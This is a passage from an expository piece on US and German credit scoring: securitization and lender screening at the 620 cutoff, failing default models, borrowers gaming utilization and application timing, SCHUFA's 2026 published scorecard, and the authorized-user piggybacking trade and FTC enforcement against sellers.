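Keys and colleagues replied that this result came from pooling two different markets. They argued that private-label buyers bought a different kind of loan than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did, and that only private-label buyers used 620 as a purchasing rule, for low-documentation loans. When they separated the markets, they found jumps in both sales and defaults only for those loans. Their published reply, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), adds that lenders' decisions depended on how long a loan took to sell. A lender that holds a loan for several more months bears its risk during that time, even if the loan eventually sells.

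Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, dispute the separation. Of the loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, 18 percent belonged to one of those companies at one time and to a private-label buyer at another. So the buyers were competing for at least some of the same loans. Bubb and Kaufman also looked at three groups in which the two kinds of buyer couldn't be mixed up:

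- loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bought;
- loans from 2008 and 2009, after the private-label market had collapsed;
- "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

In all three, they found jumps in defaults at credit score cutoffs without matching jumps in the share of loans sold. The jump at 620 also kept growing until at least 2010, well after most private-label buyers had left the market.

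They also object to studying low-documentation loans alone. Asking for proof of income is a form of screening, and the proportion of low-documentation loans jumps at 620, so comparing only these loans means selecting borrowers by something that changes at the cutoff. The comparison assumes that borrowers at 619 and 621 are alike, and in this sample they may not be.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In data from one lender that Keys and colleagues analysed for their reply, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from a base of more than 90 percent. The default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12 percent. If the lender sold 91 percent of its loans at 619, the share it kept would have fallen from 9 percent to 7.3 percent. So small a change in the lender's own risk seems unlikely to have nearly doubled its defaults.

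Keys and colleagues also tested their explanation using laws against predatory lending in New Jersey and Georgia, which they say sharply reduced securitization until the states repealed them. The jump in defaults returned after the repeal, which they took as support for their explanation. But the laws also restricted risky lending directly, for example by requiring counselling before certain loans in Georgia. Bubb and Kaufman found no effect on the share of loans sold, so the episode does little to distinguish the two explanations.

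Bubb and Kaufman explain the cause more convincingly, and the 620 evidence no longer gives much reason to think that securitization made lenders careless. But both sides agree that lenders investigated people less once their scores passed 620, and that these people defaulted more than people with slightly lower scores. A cutoff can therefore make a score misleading near the line even if no borrower manipulates it, because lenders check other information less once a score passes the cutoff.

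### A default model from before the boom

The second line of evidence doesn't depend on the 620 cutoff. Rajan and colleagues (2015) studied securitized subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. They argue that lenders increasingly chose borrowers by the characteristics reported to investors and ignored the rest. The 2009 draft of their paper gives the yearly figures.

They began with interest rates. A lender that has looked closely at an applicant will charge more if it finds something worrying, so two people with the same score may pay different rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997, but 50 percent by 2006. Rates also became more alike among people with the same score, especially below 600. If cheaper funding had led lenders to accept riskier people, rates at a given score should have spread out instead. They add in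 the published article that interest rates became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased, as we would expect if rates no longer reflected what lenders had found out for themselves.

They then fitted a default model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model estimated the chance of default within two years from the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and any penalty for early repayment. It weighted these factors differently for full- and low-documentation loans. Without changing the weights, they used the model to predict defaults on loans from each of the next six years. The predicted default rate is the actual rate minus the model's average error.

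| Year of loan | Average credit score | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Average scores rose by 25 points between 2001 and 2006. Partly for that reason, the old model rated the 2006 loans as safer than the 2001 loans, but the 2006 loans defaulted twice as often. The true gap is probably larger, because the data end in May 2008, less than two years after many of the 2006 loans were made.

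The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, for whom a lender's own investigation would have been most valuable. For the 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers with scores 70 points higher. These errors concern how many people default at a given score, which is a separate question from whether people with higher scores still defaulted less than people with lower ones.

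Refitting the model each year with all the earlier loans helped, but it still underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 15.1 points. The authors also fitted separate models for low-documentation and full-documentation loans and updated them in the same way. The two models had about the same errors for loans from 2001 and 2002, but by 2006 the low-documentation model underpredicted defaults by 20.1 points, compared with 9.8 for the full-documentation model. As a check, the authors used still earlier loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, and the predictions were within about a point of the actual rate.

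Rajan and colleagues considered whether borrowers had caused the errors by gaming their own scores, as Dana did. They reasoned that a temporarily inflated score should fall soon after the borrower gets the loan. In a second set of data that tracked scores over time, such falls were more common among borrowers with *high* scores, and no more common on low-documentation loans than on others. The model's errors followed the opposite pattern. They also pointed out that a lender who read the credit report carefully might notice the manipulation, so failing to notice it would itself be a failure to collect soft information.

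Standard & Poor's, whose default model helped set the ratings on mortgage securities, raised its predicted defaults for no-documentation loans by about 60 percent in November 2007. By then investors had already bought the securities. Rajan and colleagues also compared their prediction errors with the cushion against losses that protected the safest investors in each pool of loans from 2005 and 2006. Pools with larger errors didn't reliably have thicker cushions, which suggests the rating agencies had missed the change or ignored it.

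### Falling house prices

Falling house prices are a simpler explanation for many of the defaults. While prices are rising, a borrower who can't make the payments can usually sell the house or refinance. Once prices fall, the house may be worth less than the debt. A model fitted to loans from the late 1990s would have had little data on what happens then.

This can't easily explain the earliest errors. The national house price index didn't fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so loans made up to 2004 generally had two years of rising prices. The model still underpredicted their defaults by 4 to 8 points.

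House prices mattered a great deal for the later loans. Rajan and colleagues added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan to their yearly updated model, though no forecaster could have known it. The shortfall dropped from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006. They say about half the error remained, but for 2006 it was only 40 percent. House prices may explain some of the remaining error too, since a state average hides neighbourhoods where prices fell much further.

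A broader test comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, used millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including prime loans and loans that lenders kept. They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in every year. The model for 2006 underpredicted the number of defaults on loans made just one year later, by 37 percent for home-purchase loans and 52 percent for refinancing loans. Giving the model the actual later path of house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment reduced these errors to 12 and 32 percent.

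Kiefer and Mayock also found large errors after 2008, when private-label securitization had almost disappeared. A model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 purchase loans by 42 percent, even with perfect knowledge of those economic trends. A random forest, a machine-learning method that can capture more complicated patterns, usually did worse than the standard model. Kiefer and Mayock conclude that default models are unstable whenever economic conditions change. They call the securitization explanation unsatisfying because the models kept failing when there was little private-label securitization.

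Their results show that a failed forecast alone doesn't prove lenders cut corners, but they don't rule out that lenders did so during the boom years. Lenders became much stricter after the crisis, and if they also began to check things that don't appear in the data, a model fitted to earlier loans would overpredict defaults. This would be the reverse of the telephone example. Securitization is only one of the reasons a lender might investigate more or less.

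The strongest evidence that lenders' choices mattered before the crisis is the growing gap between low- and full-documentation loans. The postal areas where each kind was most concentrated overlapped by about 82 percent, so local house prices should have affected both similarly. Rajan and colleagues report that the gap remained after they accounted for state house prices. But the borrowers may also have changed. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida (2015) found that most of the extra risk on low-documentation loans came from people who could have proved their income but chose not to, and who were more likely to have exaggerated it. If more of these people applied as the loans became popular, defaults at a given score would have risen even if lenders were as careful as before.

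Changes in who got loans probably explain most of the modest errors before 2005 and less than half of the much larger errors in 2005 and 2006. We can't tell from the data how much of the error these changes explain came from careless lenders and how much from dishonest applicants. The two occurred together, since an applicant could benefit from inventing a salary only if the lender didn't check it.

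### Rules after the crisis

Congress accepted the argument that lenders needed to bear more of the risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies that securitize mortgages, or the lenders that made them, to keep a 5 percent stake in the loans. That may be too little to change a lender's behaviour. In the invented example, a lender that kept 5 percent of its loans would still lose $1.4 million by telephoning employers.

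Other new rules dealt with the missing information directly and, according to Ambrose and colleagues, practically ended low-documentation lending. They warn that this shuts out self-employed people who earn enough to repay but can't easily prove it. Regulators have instead loosened the requirements for checking house values. Kiefer and Mayock note that since October 2019, regulated lenders have been able to make home loans of up to $400,000 without a full appraisal, up from $250,000. They can often use a computer's estimate of the home's value instead.

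## Published scoring factors and well-timed payments, from about 2000

Mortgage lenders who treated 620 as a dividing line could see an applicant's credit score, but until about 2000 the applicant usually couldn't. New laws and websites then gave Americans access to their scores and the main factors behind them. Borrowers found that they could change some of those factors within weeks by timing their payments and applications. American scoring companies have since tried to make timing matter less, and they still keep their formulas secret. Germany's largest credit bureau, by contrast, published the points behind its scores in March 2026.

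### From refusal letters to free scores

Borrowers first learned what was in the formula from refusal letters. Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. When a lender relies on a credit score, the scorer supplies these as *reason codes*, usually up to four. One way to choose them is to pick the characteristics on which the applicant falls furthest below the maximum points. On the invented scorecard, Dana falls 150 points short on utilization, 120 on late payments and 40 on account age, so her letter would list those three in that order. She would learn what to work on first, but not how many points she would gain.

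The score itself stayed hidden for longer. In 1996 Congress specified that credit bureaus didn't have to show it to consumers. In early 2000 the online lender E-Loan began giving people their scores for free, but its credit data supplier cut it off. That September California passed a law requiring disclosure of scores to mortgage applicants. By the time the law took effect in July 2001, Fair Isaac had begun selling people their own scores through a website, myFICO.

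Congress followed in December 2003 with the same law that created the identity-theft block. The law gave everyone the right to buy a credit score from a bureau for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that held it down. Mortgage lenders had to give applicants, for free, the score they used. Since July 2011, lenders have also had to disclose a score when they use it to refuse someone or charge them more.

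Free scores spread for commercial reasons. Credit Karma, founded in 2007, gives people their scores and earns money when they take out the cards and loans it advertises. In 2013 FICO began letting lenders show customers the scores the lenders had already bought. Many of these services include a simulator, which estimates how a score would change if the person paid off a card or opened a new one.

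FICO has published the rough weight of each group of factors, such as 35 percent for payment history and 30 percent for amounts owed, but not the points it assigns. According to myFICO's *How do authorized user accounts impact the FICO Score*, the company releases only the score, reason codes and exclusion codes, to protect its intellectual property and "prevent reverse engineering".

The same website hosts a forum where borrowers attempt just that. Members change one thing, such as the number of cards that report a balance, and post their scores before and after. One of their rules, "all zero except one," is to pay every card down to zero before it reports, apart from one with a small balance, because a file with no card balances scores slightly lower. The experiments are rough, since other things in a file often change in the same month, and each borrower gets only about one try a month.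 But the forum lets thousands of borrowers pool their results.

### One month at 5 percent

Suppose Marcus owes $8,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, a utilization of 80 percent. His accounts are three years old on average and he has no late payments. On the invented scorecard he gets 650 − 80 + 60 + 200 = 830, which means 170 out of 1,000 people like him would default.

Marcus then does what Dana did. He borrows $7,500 from his sister for a few days around the reporting date and applies for a car loan before he pays her back. His reported utilization falls to 5 percent and his score rises to 910, though he owes $8,000 throughout. The car lender expects 9 percent of people with his score to default, but his risk is still 17 percent.

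Priya charges $4,000 a month to a card with a $5,000 limit and pays the whole bill when it arrives. Her card company also reports a utilization of 80 percent, because it sends the balance before she pays. If she pays $3,750 two days early, the reported figure falls to 5 percent. This is the same tactic Marcus used, but Priya never carries debt from one month to the next, so her early payment corrects a misleading figure. Marcus's payment creates one, and a scorer that uses only the latest balance can't distinguish the two cases.

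### Higher limits, delayed applications and rapid rescoring

Marcus could also lower his utilization without paying down his debt. If the card company doubles his limit to $20,000, he uses 40 percent of it and his score rises by 50 points. Whether this is gaming depends on what he does next. The $12,000 of unused credit could help him keep up with his payments in a bad month, but he may also spend it. Gross and Souleles (2002), in *Do Liquidity Constraints and Interest Rates Matter for Consumer Behavior?*, found that card debt rose by 10 to 14 cents for every extra dollar of credit limit. The card company's approval may also give other lenders evidence about whether Marcus will repay, since the company has seen how he pays.

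The timing of credit applications also affects scores. FICO scores count most credit inquiries from the past year against the borrower, but treat several mortgage or car loan inquiries within a short period as one, so that people can compare offers. Comparing five mortgages in a fortnight uses this rule as the scorer intended. A borrower who plans to open three new cards, but waits until the day after the mortgage closes, is gaming the score. The mortgage lender sees no inquiries for those cards and lends to someone who is about to take on more debt. Giving up the cards altogether would be improvement rather than gaming, because the borrower would not take on the extra debt.

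Borrowers normally have to wait for the next monthly report before a lower balance affects their scores. A mortgage lender can shorten the wait through *rapid rescoring*. The lender sends the bureau proof of payment, usually through a company that resells credit reports, and the bureau updates the file within days. Borrowers can't order this themselves. If a borrower has really paid off a card, rapid rescoring makes the score accurate sooner. It also works for Marcus, because his balance really is $500 on the day he documents it.

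Loan officers have a reason to help, since they may lose the sale if an applicant's score falls a few points short of a cutoff. Software companies such as CreditXpert sell them tools that calculate which changes would lift a borrower to a target score. A loan officer can test dozens of combinations in an afternoon, applying far more optimization pressure than Marcus could alone. A lender that plans to sell the loan also has less reason to ask where the money for the payment came from.

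### Little evidence on how common it is

Researchers have published very little on how many people time their payments like Marcus, or on how much this weakens credit scores. In one of the few attempts to test this, Rajan and colleagues looked for subprime borrowers whose scores fell soon after they got a loan. They found these drops more often among people with high scores than among the riskier borrowers whose defaults their model had missed. But the new loan's added debt can also lower a score, so this is only a rough measure of gaming.

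A small amount of gaming would be hard to notice. Suppose 5 percent of the people with a score of 910 should have scored 830. The lender would expect 90 defaults per 1,000 loans and get 94. A slightly weaker economy could easily produce the same increase.

There is better evidence that showing people their scores leads to some improvement. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive emails saying that their latest FICO score was ready to view. These borrowers became less likely to fall behind on their payments, and their average score rose slightly. The experiment tested a reminder to look at a score rather than access to a simulator or a forum, so it provides little evidence about people who set out to reach a particular number.

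### Two years of balances

Scorers responded to the snapshot problem by looking further back. Fannie Mae began using 24 months of card balances in its automated mortgage reviews in 2016. VantageScore 4.0, announced in 2017, and FICO Score 10 T, announced in 2020, also use balance histories, which the industry calls *trended data*. Mortgage lenders have been slow to adopt these versions. Trended data is mainly meant to improve predictions by separating people whose debts are growing from people who are paying them down, but it also makes one-month tricks less useful.

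To see how this works, suppose the invented scorecard used average utilization over 24 months. After 23 months at 80 percent and one at 5 percent, Marcus's average is 76.9 percent, so he gains nothing. With *k* months at 5 percent, his average is

80 − (75 × *k* / 24) = 80 − 3.125*k* percent.

He needs 10 such months to fall below 50 percent and 23 to fall below 10 percent. His sister would have to lend him the money for most of a year before he gained any points.

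But a borrower who really pays off $7,500 has to wait just as long. The scorer could give more weight to recent months, or add points for a falling balance, but then Marcus would benefit too. Real models use more detailed summaries than a plain average, but their designers face the same choice between recognizing improvement quickly and resisting gaming.

A longer history also omits debts that nobody reports. If Marcus moves his balance permanently to a loan from his sister, his record will look better each month. Priya's history of $4,000 balances could belong to someone who pays in full or to someone who never pays off the debt, and the scorer needs the monthly payment amounts to tell the two apart. The CFPB reported in 2023 that the largest card companies were withholding those amounts from the bureaus. One likely reason is that rivals could use the data to identify the card companies'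 most profitable customers.

### The argument over secrecy

The usual argument for secrecy is that if a scorer published every range and point value, Marcus would know exactly how much to borrow from his sister. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe a repeated contest in which people change their behaviour to get better treatment and the scorer adjusts its formula in response. They argue that laws on disclosure and fairness change this contest, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal freedom. A scorer that must reveal its formula could change it more often or rely on things people can't easily change, and either response might treat honest borrowers worse.

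Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game a disclosed formula in fewer situations than its owners claim. In their analysis, the risk depends on how closely a proxy is tied to what the scorer wants to know, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to wrong decisions. By these standards, utilization is easy to game, because a borrower can change it in a day without changing the debt. Payment history is much harder to game, because someone who learns that late payments lower a score by 120 points can avoid the drop by paying on time, which is what the lender wanted.

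Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Dana is more likely to notice a wrongly recorded late payment if she knows how much it lowers her score. A forum or a loan officer's software can recover much of a secret formula, so secrecy mostly hides it from people without that help. Secrecy is therefore easiest to justify for a few details, such as the exact utilization ranges, rather than for the whole formula.

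### Germany publishes the points

SCHUFA, a private company that holds data on about 68 million people, long kept its scoring formula secret. It still did so when it released a score simulator in 2022, and its stated reason was to prevent manipulation, according to Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022). It then spent several years building a score that people could calculate themselves, and introduced it on 17 March 2026, as Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*.

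The score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the range for each. The table groups the 899 points above the minimum by what a person would have to do to earn them.

| What earns the points | Criteria | Points at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Paying debts | Payment defaults | 164 |
| Waiting for years | Age of oldest bank contract (69), oldest credit card (81) and current address (94) | 244 |
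| Applying and borrowing less | Recent applications for accounts and cards (117), other recent inquiries (99), new instalment loans (66), age of newest credit line (36) | 318 |
| Having certain loans, or none | Longest remaining loan term (61), loan status (19), mortgage (55) | 135 |
| Proving identity | Identity check by a bank, for example | 38 |

None of the criteria measures how much of a card limit someone uses, so Marcus's trick would earn him nothing. The largest criterion is hard to fake. SCHUFA's *Payment disruption criteria* gives 264 points to someone with no defaults on record, but only 100 to someone who has just settled one, rising to 152 after two years. While a reported default remains unpaid, SCHUFA gives no score and tells the lender about the default. A long account history is also hard to fake, since a credit card earns the full 81 points only after 15 years.

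Timing still matters for applications. SCHUFA gives 117 points to someone who has not applied for a bank account or card in the past year, 82 for one application, 44 for two and none for three or more. It counts all applications and new contracts within 28 days as one, so that people can compare offers. Taken literally, this rule gives 82 points to someone who opens three cards within 28 days and none to someone who opens them over six months. The rule is now public, so anyone can use it, though a bank can still refuse the second or third card.

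Even before anyone could game SCHUFA's new score, making it understandable had left it less accurate than it could have been, though SCHUFA has not said by how much. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, the company said at a presentation before the launch that newer data alone would have made its predictions significantly better. But it also removed most of the interactions between factors, as well as factors that it found hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards. These removals offset the gain, and SCHUFA expected the new score to predict about as well as the old ones.

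Publication has also led some people to change their behavior. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organizations, describes people who feel forced to consider their score before switching to a cheaper provider. Someone who stays with an expensive bank only to protect their score is gaming it and losing money. The federation collected these accounts from advice centres between March and May 2026 and warns that they can't show how common the problem is. In a lecture before the launch, Blasek (2025) had already asked whether the criteria would discourage people from switching.

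Many Germans may not know the rules well enough to use them. A survey described in Fiedler's *SCHUFA-Score* (2026) found that most had never looked up their score. Interest then grew quickly, with more than 900,000 new users registering with SCHUFA and its partner service bonify in the first five weeks, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*.

Lenders have moved more slowly. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reported that about a quarter of the companies that had used its older industry scores had switched to the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected half to have switched by the end of 2026 and has given the rest until the end of 2028.

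SCHUFA hasn't published everything it sells, either. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) summarizes reporting that SCHUFA has offered banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, and that some large customers can buy further data from a pool of 40 criteria. The company replies that it never promised to offer only one score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) accepts that a bank needs different information for a €500,000 mortgage than for a €5,000 loan, but argues that the additional products damage the trust SCHUFA was trying to build. These products may also protect lenders, because applicants can tailor their behaviour to the twelve public criteria but not to criteria they don't know about.

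German courts are still deciding how much SCHUFA must explain. Hesse (2026) reports in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that the Federal Court of Justice set aside four rulings on the subject on 21 October 2026, so the company doesn't have to disclose more for now, but that the court also strengthened consumers' position on proof. The cases return to Dresden for a new hearing. A new federal law on scoring, which took effect in November, adds transparency requirements.

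SCHUFA doesn't appear to have published any default rates for the new score since its launch, and most loans that lenders have approved with it are too recent to judge. During the long transition, SCHUFA could test the old argument for secrecy by calculating both the old and new scores for the same people and checking which better predicts later defaults. If publication encourages gaming, the new score should become less accurate each year relative to the old ones. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because the old scores use much of the same data, so a borrower who games the new score may raise the old ones too.

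## Renting another person's account history, from 2007

In the United States, a borrower could get a 15-year-old account onto their credit report within weeks by paying a stranger to add them to a card. Unlike a well-timed payment, which can lower a reported balance, this could make the borrower's credit history look longer. The loophole came from a 1975 rule meant to help married women, and firms began selling access to it in 2007.

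### A rule for married women

An *authorized user* is a person who may use someone else's card without owing its debts. In the early 1970s, many lenders reported a couple's joint accounts under only the husband's name, so a wife could help manage those accounts for years and still have nothing in her own file when she applied for a loan. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and the Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B to carry it out.

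Avery and colleagues trace how the regulation came to affect credit scores. Since 1975, it has required a lender that reports an account to the credit bureaus to report it for both the account holder and any spouse who is an authorized user. It has also required lenders judging an application to consider the history of any account the applicant uses through a spouse, if that history is available.

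The Federal Reserve had reasons to think this history was informative. Some state laws made one spouse liable for the other's debts, and spouses who were authorized users often did as much as the account holder to keep up the payments.

Regulation B requires lenders to report only authorized users who are spouses, but lenders may report every authorized user, according to the official commentary of the CFPB, which took over the regulation in 2011. Most lenders reported them all without saying which were spouses, so a credit file shows that someone is an authorized user, but not whether the cardholder is their husband, their mother or a stranger. Lenders had to count spouses' accounts but couldn't identify them, so the safest course was to count every authorized user's account. FICO scores traditionally gave these accounts the same weight as a person's own.

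Card companies can't easily limit the practice to families either. In *Mitigating the challenges of 'piggybacking'*, Kratovil quotes official guidance that lenders that accept spouses as authorized users may not refuse other people.

### Nineteen years of history in a month

When a cardholder adds an authorized user, the account's history normally appears in the new user's credit file, including the years before they joined. *Piggybacking* means becoming an authorized user only to get that history.

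Suppose Leo has had one card for a year. He owes $1,800 on a $2,000 limit and has never paid late. On the invented scorecard he gets 650 − 150 + 0 + 200 = 700. He then pays to be added to a stranger's 19-year-old card, which has a $30,000 limit, a $200 balance and a perfect record. His accounts now average ten years old, and his utilization is $2,000 out of $32,000, or about 6 percent. His new score is 650 + 0 + 100 + 200 = 950, so a lender would expect 5 percent of people like him to default instead of 30 percent. He still owes $1,800, and he can't spend any of the stranger's $30,000.

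The same entry could appear in the file of a woman who has paid the bill on her husband's card for 19 years. In her case, it is good evidence of how she handles debt.

In the trade that Avery and colleagues describe, a buyer typically paid a firm $1,000 to $2,000 to find a cardholder with a good account, and the cardholder could earn about $200 a month. The buyer never received the card or its number. The cardholder still took a risk, because a buyer who managed to get a card from the lender could legally run up charges on it. Brokers looked for accounts between two years and several decades old, often with credit limits above $50,000. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reports that joining the account of someone with a better payment history could add up to 400 points on the FICO versions of the time.

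Brokers can choose from many cardholders, while most people who join a relative's card take whatever account the family has, which may be a poor one. LendingTree found that people with scores of 620 to 659 who became authorized users lost an average of 18 points within three months. Those whose utilization rose lost an average of 34 points.

### Fair Isaac drops the accounts, then restores them

In June 2007 Fair Isaac announced that its next score, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts. It blamed a new kind of credit-repair firm that sold other people's card histories to loan applicants. It also said its research showed the new version would predict better without these accounts. That claim is hard to interpret because other changes in the new formula could have produced the improvement.

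The exclusion would also have affected families. Kiplinger's *Sharing Your Credit History With a Child* reported that from September, children would no longer benefit from being authorized users on a parent's card.

Several banks objected because they had relied on FICO scores to meet their duty to consider a spouse's accounts, and a score without those accounts would force them to find another way. Tom Quinn, a Fair Isaac vice president, told American Banker that these banks had said they wouldn't use the new version. On 31 July 2008 Fair Isaac (2008) announced that it would put the accounts back. It estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorized users.

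It is debatable whether the law required this. VantageScore had left authorized-user accounts out of its score from the start, and its chief executive, Barrett Burns, said lenders who used a score without these accounts complied with the law just as well. Regulation B puts the duty on lenders, so a lender could in principle meet it by reviewing a spouse's accounts separately. But that would take extra work on every application, and the banks that objected were Fair Isaac's customers.

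Fair Isaac said it had found a "patent-pending" way to count genuine authorized users while reducing the effect of tampering. It didn't disclose the method. Quinn conceded that some abuse would still be possible, because nobody could know for certain whether an authorized user was a relative or a stranger. He also said genuine users would gain less than before.

A filter would have trouble catching buyers without also harming genuine users. Suppose there were 50 million genuine users and 100,000 people who had paid strangers. A filter that caught 90 percent of the buyers and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the genuine users would flag 90,000 buyers and a million genuine users. It might compare surnames or addresses, but many couples have different surnames, and students often live away from their parents. Giving a suspicious account less weight does less harm to a wrongly flagged spouse than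 ignoring the account, but it also leaves the buyer with part of the gain.

The filter did nothing for lenders that kept using older FICO versions, as many did for years.

### The Federal Reserve's simulation

Avery and colleagues measured how much a buyer could gain. They added one imaginary card to each of 232,467 people's credit files from June 2003. The card dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Its age and limit were both at the 90th percentile. They then recalculated everyone's score with the FRB base model, which ranks people from 0 to 100.

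| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Subprime borrowers who became near-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 27.2% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 46.8% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 41.0% |
| More than ten accounts of their own | 53.7 | 3.5 | 18.6% |
| No delinquencies in the past two years | 61.5 | 7.1 | 62.6% |
| Two or more delinquencies in the past two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 7.9% |

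The average gain of 6.9 points equals about 35 FICO points. The scores of people with thin files rose from 44.6 to 64.0, or nearly 100 FICO points. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to near-prime, and about a third of near-prime borrowers reached prime. These gains are for one buyer when everyone else's file stays the same, since people can't all move up a ranking by buying accounts.

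The card helped most when a file contained few other accounts. It can double the average account age in a file with one account, but it hardly changes the average in a file with 20. It also can't remove a late payment. If Dana joined the same card as Leo, her score would rise, but it would still be 120 points lower because of the late payment.

Some people with thin files even lost points. A third account moved them off the scorecard for thin files, and those with a serious delinquency or a debt in collection moved to the "dirty" scorecard, where they could score lower. Avery and colleagues point out that most commercial scores have more scorecards than their three, so such surprises may be more common in practice.

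Avery and colleagues describe their imaginary card as a reasonable upper limit on what a buyer could gain. Real accounts might be worse, and the cardholder might start paying late. But brokers offered limits well above $15,000, and a buyer with enough money could join more than one card. The simulation also used files and scoring weights from before the trade began. They didn't try to estimate how many people paid for accounts, and thought it might be impossible to tell from credit bureau data.

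### Dropping the accounts barely changed the predictions

Fair Isaac had first planned to ignore authorized-user accounts altogether. To see how much this would reduce accuracy, Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts and recalculated its weights. They tested how well each version predicted repayment on accounts opened in the second half of 2003. The KS statistic was 57.1 with authorized-user accounts and 57.0 without them.

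That small difference hides larger ones within groups.

| Group | KS with authorized-user accounts | KS without them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Three to five accounts of their own | 51.6 | 53.6 |
| Married | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Single | 52.9 | 53.9 |

The accounts improved predictions for married people and made them slightly worse for single people. We would expect this if a spouse's account is more informative about how a person repays than other people's accounts are. But the differences are small, and a second measure of predictive power hardly changed for either group. The results for people with few accounts also point in opposite directions, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

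If people with thin files do gain the most from piggybacking, it is harder for a scorer to decide whether to count authorized-user accounts, because a genuine account also adds the most information about these people.

The original reason for counting authorized-user accounts had weakened by then. Married women averaged 16.69 accounts of their own in 2003, almost the same as the 16.72 for married men. Avery and colleagues suggest this may reflect the law's success. Removing authorized-user accounts and refitting the model lowered the average score of married women who had them by only 0.28 points.

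### What the sellers promised

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has pursued sellers mainly for deceiving their customers. In October 2008, the FTC and 24 state agencies announced action against 33 credit-repair firms. Most settled, but RCA Credit Services went to court. RCA had claimed that piggybacking would always raise customers' FICO scores into the 700s.

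FICO scientist Paul Panichelli testified for the FTC, drawing on company simulations that added clean, well-established accounts to low-scoring files. The added accounts rarely raised a low score into the 700s quickly, according to Duque-Ribeiro in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization*. The court ruled against RCA and ordered restitution.

FICO had an interest in showing that its score was hard to manipulate, but the Federal Reserve's results support the same conclusion. Many people with low scores have recent late payments, and in the simulation only 7.9 percent of subprime borrowers with two or more delinquencies moved up even one category. So the people most likely to look for credit repair were often those piggybacking helped least. The 400-point maximum gain that American Banker reported must have been very unusual.

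In 2020 the FTC settled a case against BoostMyScore, a Denver firm, and its chief executive, William Airy. According to the FTC, the firm charged from $325 to more than $4,000 and advertised its service under the heading "How to hack your credit score". It claimed that many customers gained about 120 points in as little as two weeks. It also taught cardholders how to hide what they were doing. If a card company's employee became too curious, the cardholder was to say they had to go, then hang up before the employee could transfer the call to a department that closed such accounts.

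The FTC accused BoostMyScore of making claims it couldn't support, charging illegal advance fees and misusing tradelines. The settlement included a $6.6 million judgment, most of which the FTC agreed to suspend because the defendants couldn't pay. The firm may no longer sell a place on a credit card account unless the buyer can use the account.

That last condition targets the trade itself, but it binds only the defendants in one case. Kratovil says that buying a place on a card isn't technically illegal and that an ordinary web search turns up sophisticated online shops. He works for SentiLink, which sells fraud detection, and recommends that lenders check the incomes of applicants they suspect. He also describes a conflict inside banks between credit-loss staff, who see a threat, and marketing staff, who see revenue from lending to more authorized users.

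### The family version

Parents can do for free what BoostMyScore sold. In 2023, Fortune described a TikTok video promising that a child would have a score of 800 by their 18th birthday if their parents added them to a credit card and paid it on time. NerdWallet also calls adding someone to a card a simple way to potentially raise their score, if the cardholder has paid on time.

Some parents add a child to their credit card account to teach the child how to manage a card, which could make the child more likely to repay later. If the parent keeps the card, the child gets the credit history without the practice. The credit file looks the same in both cases, so a filter that separated relatives from strangers would let both through.

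Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied authorized users in 16 years of credit data. Money (2026) reports that about 16 percent of 21-year-olds were authorized users, nearly double the share in 2010. Their scores were about 30 points higher than those of their peers. The gain ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the card.

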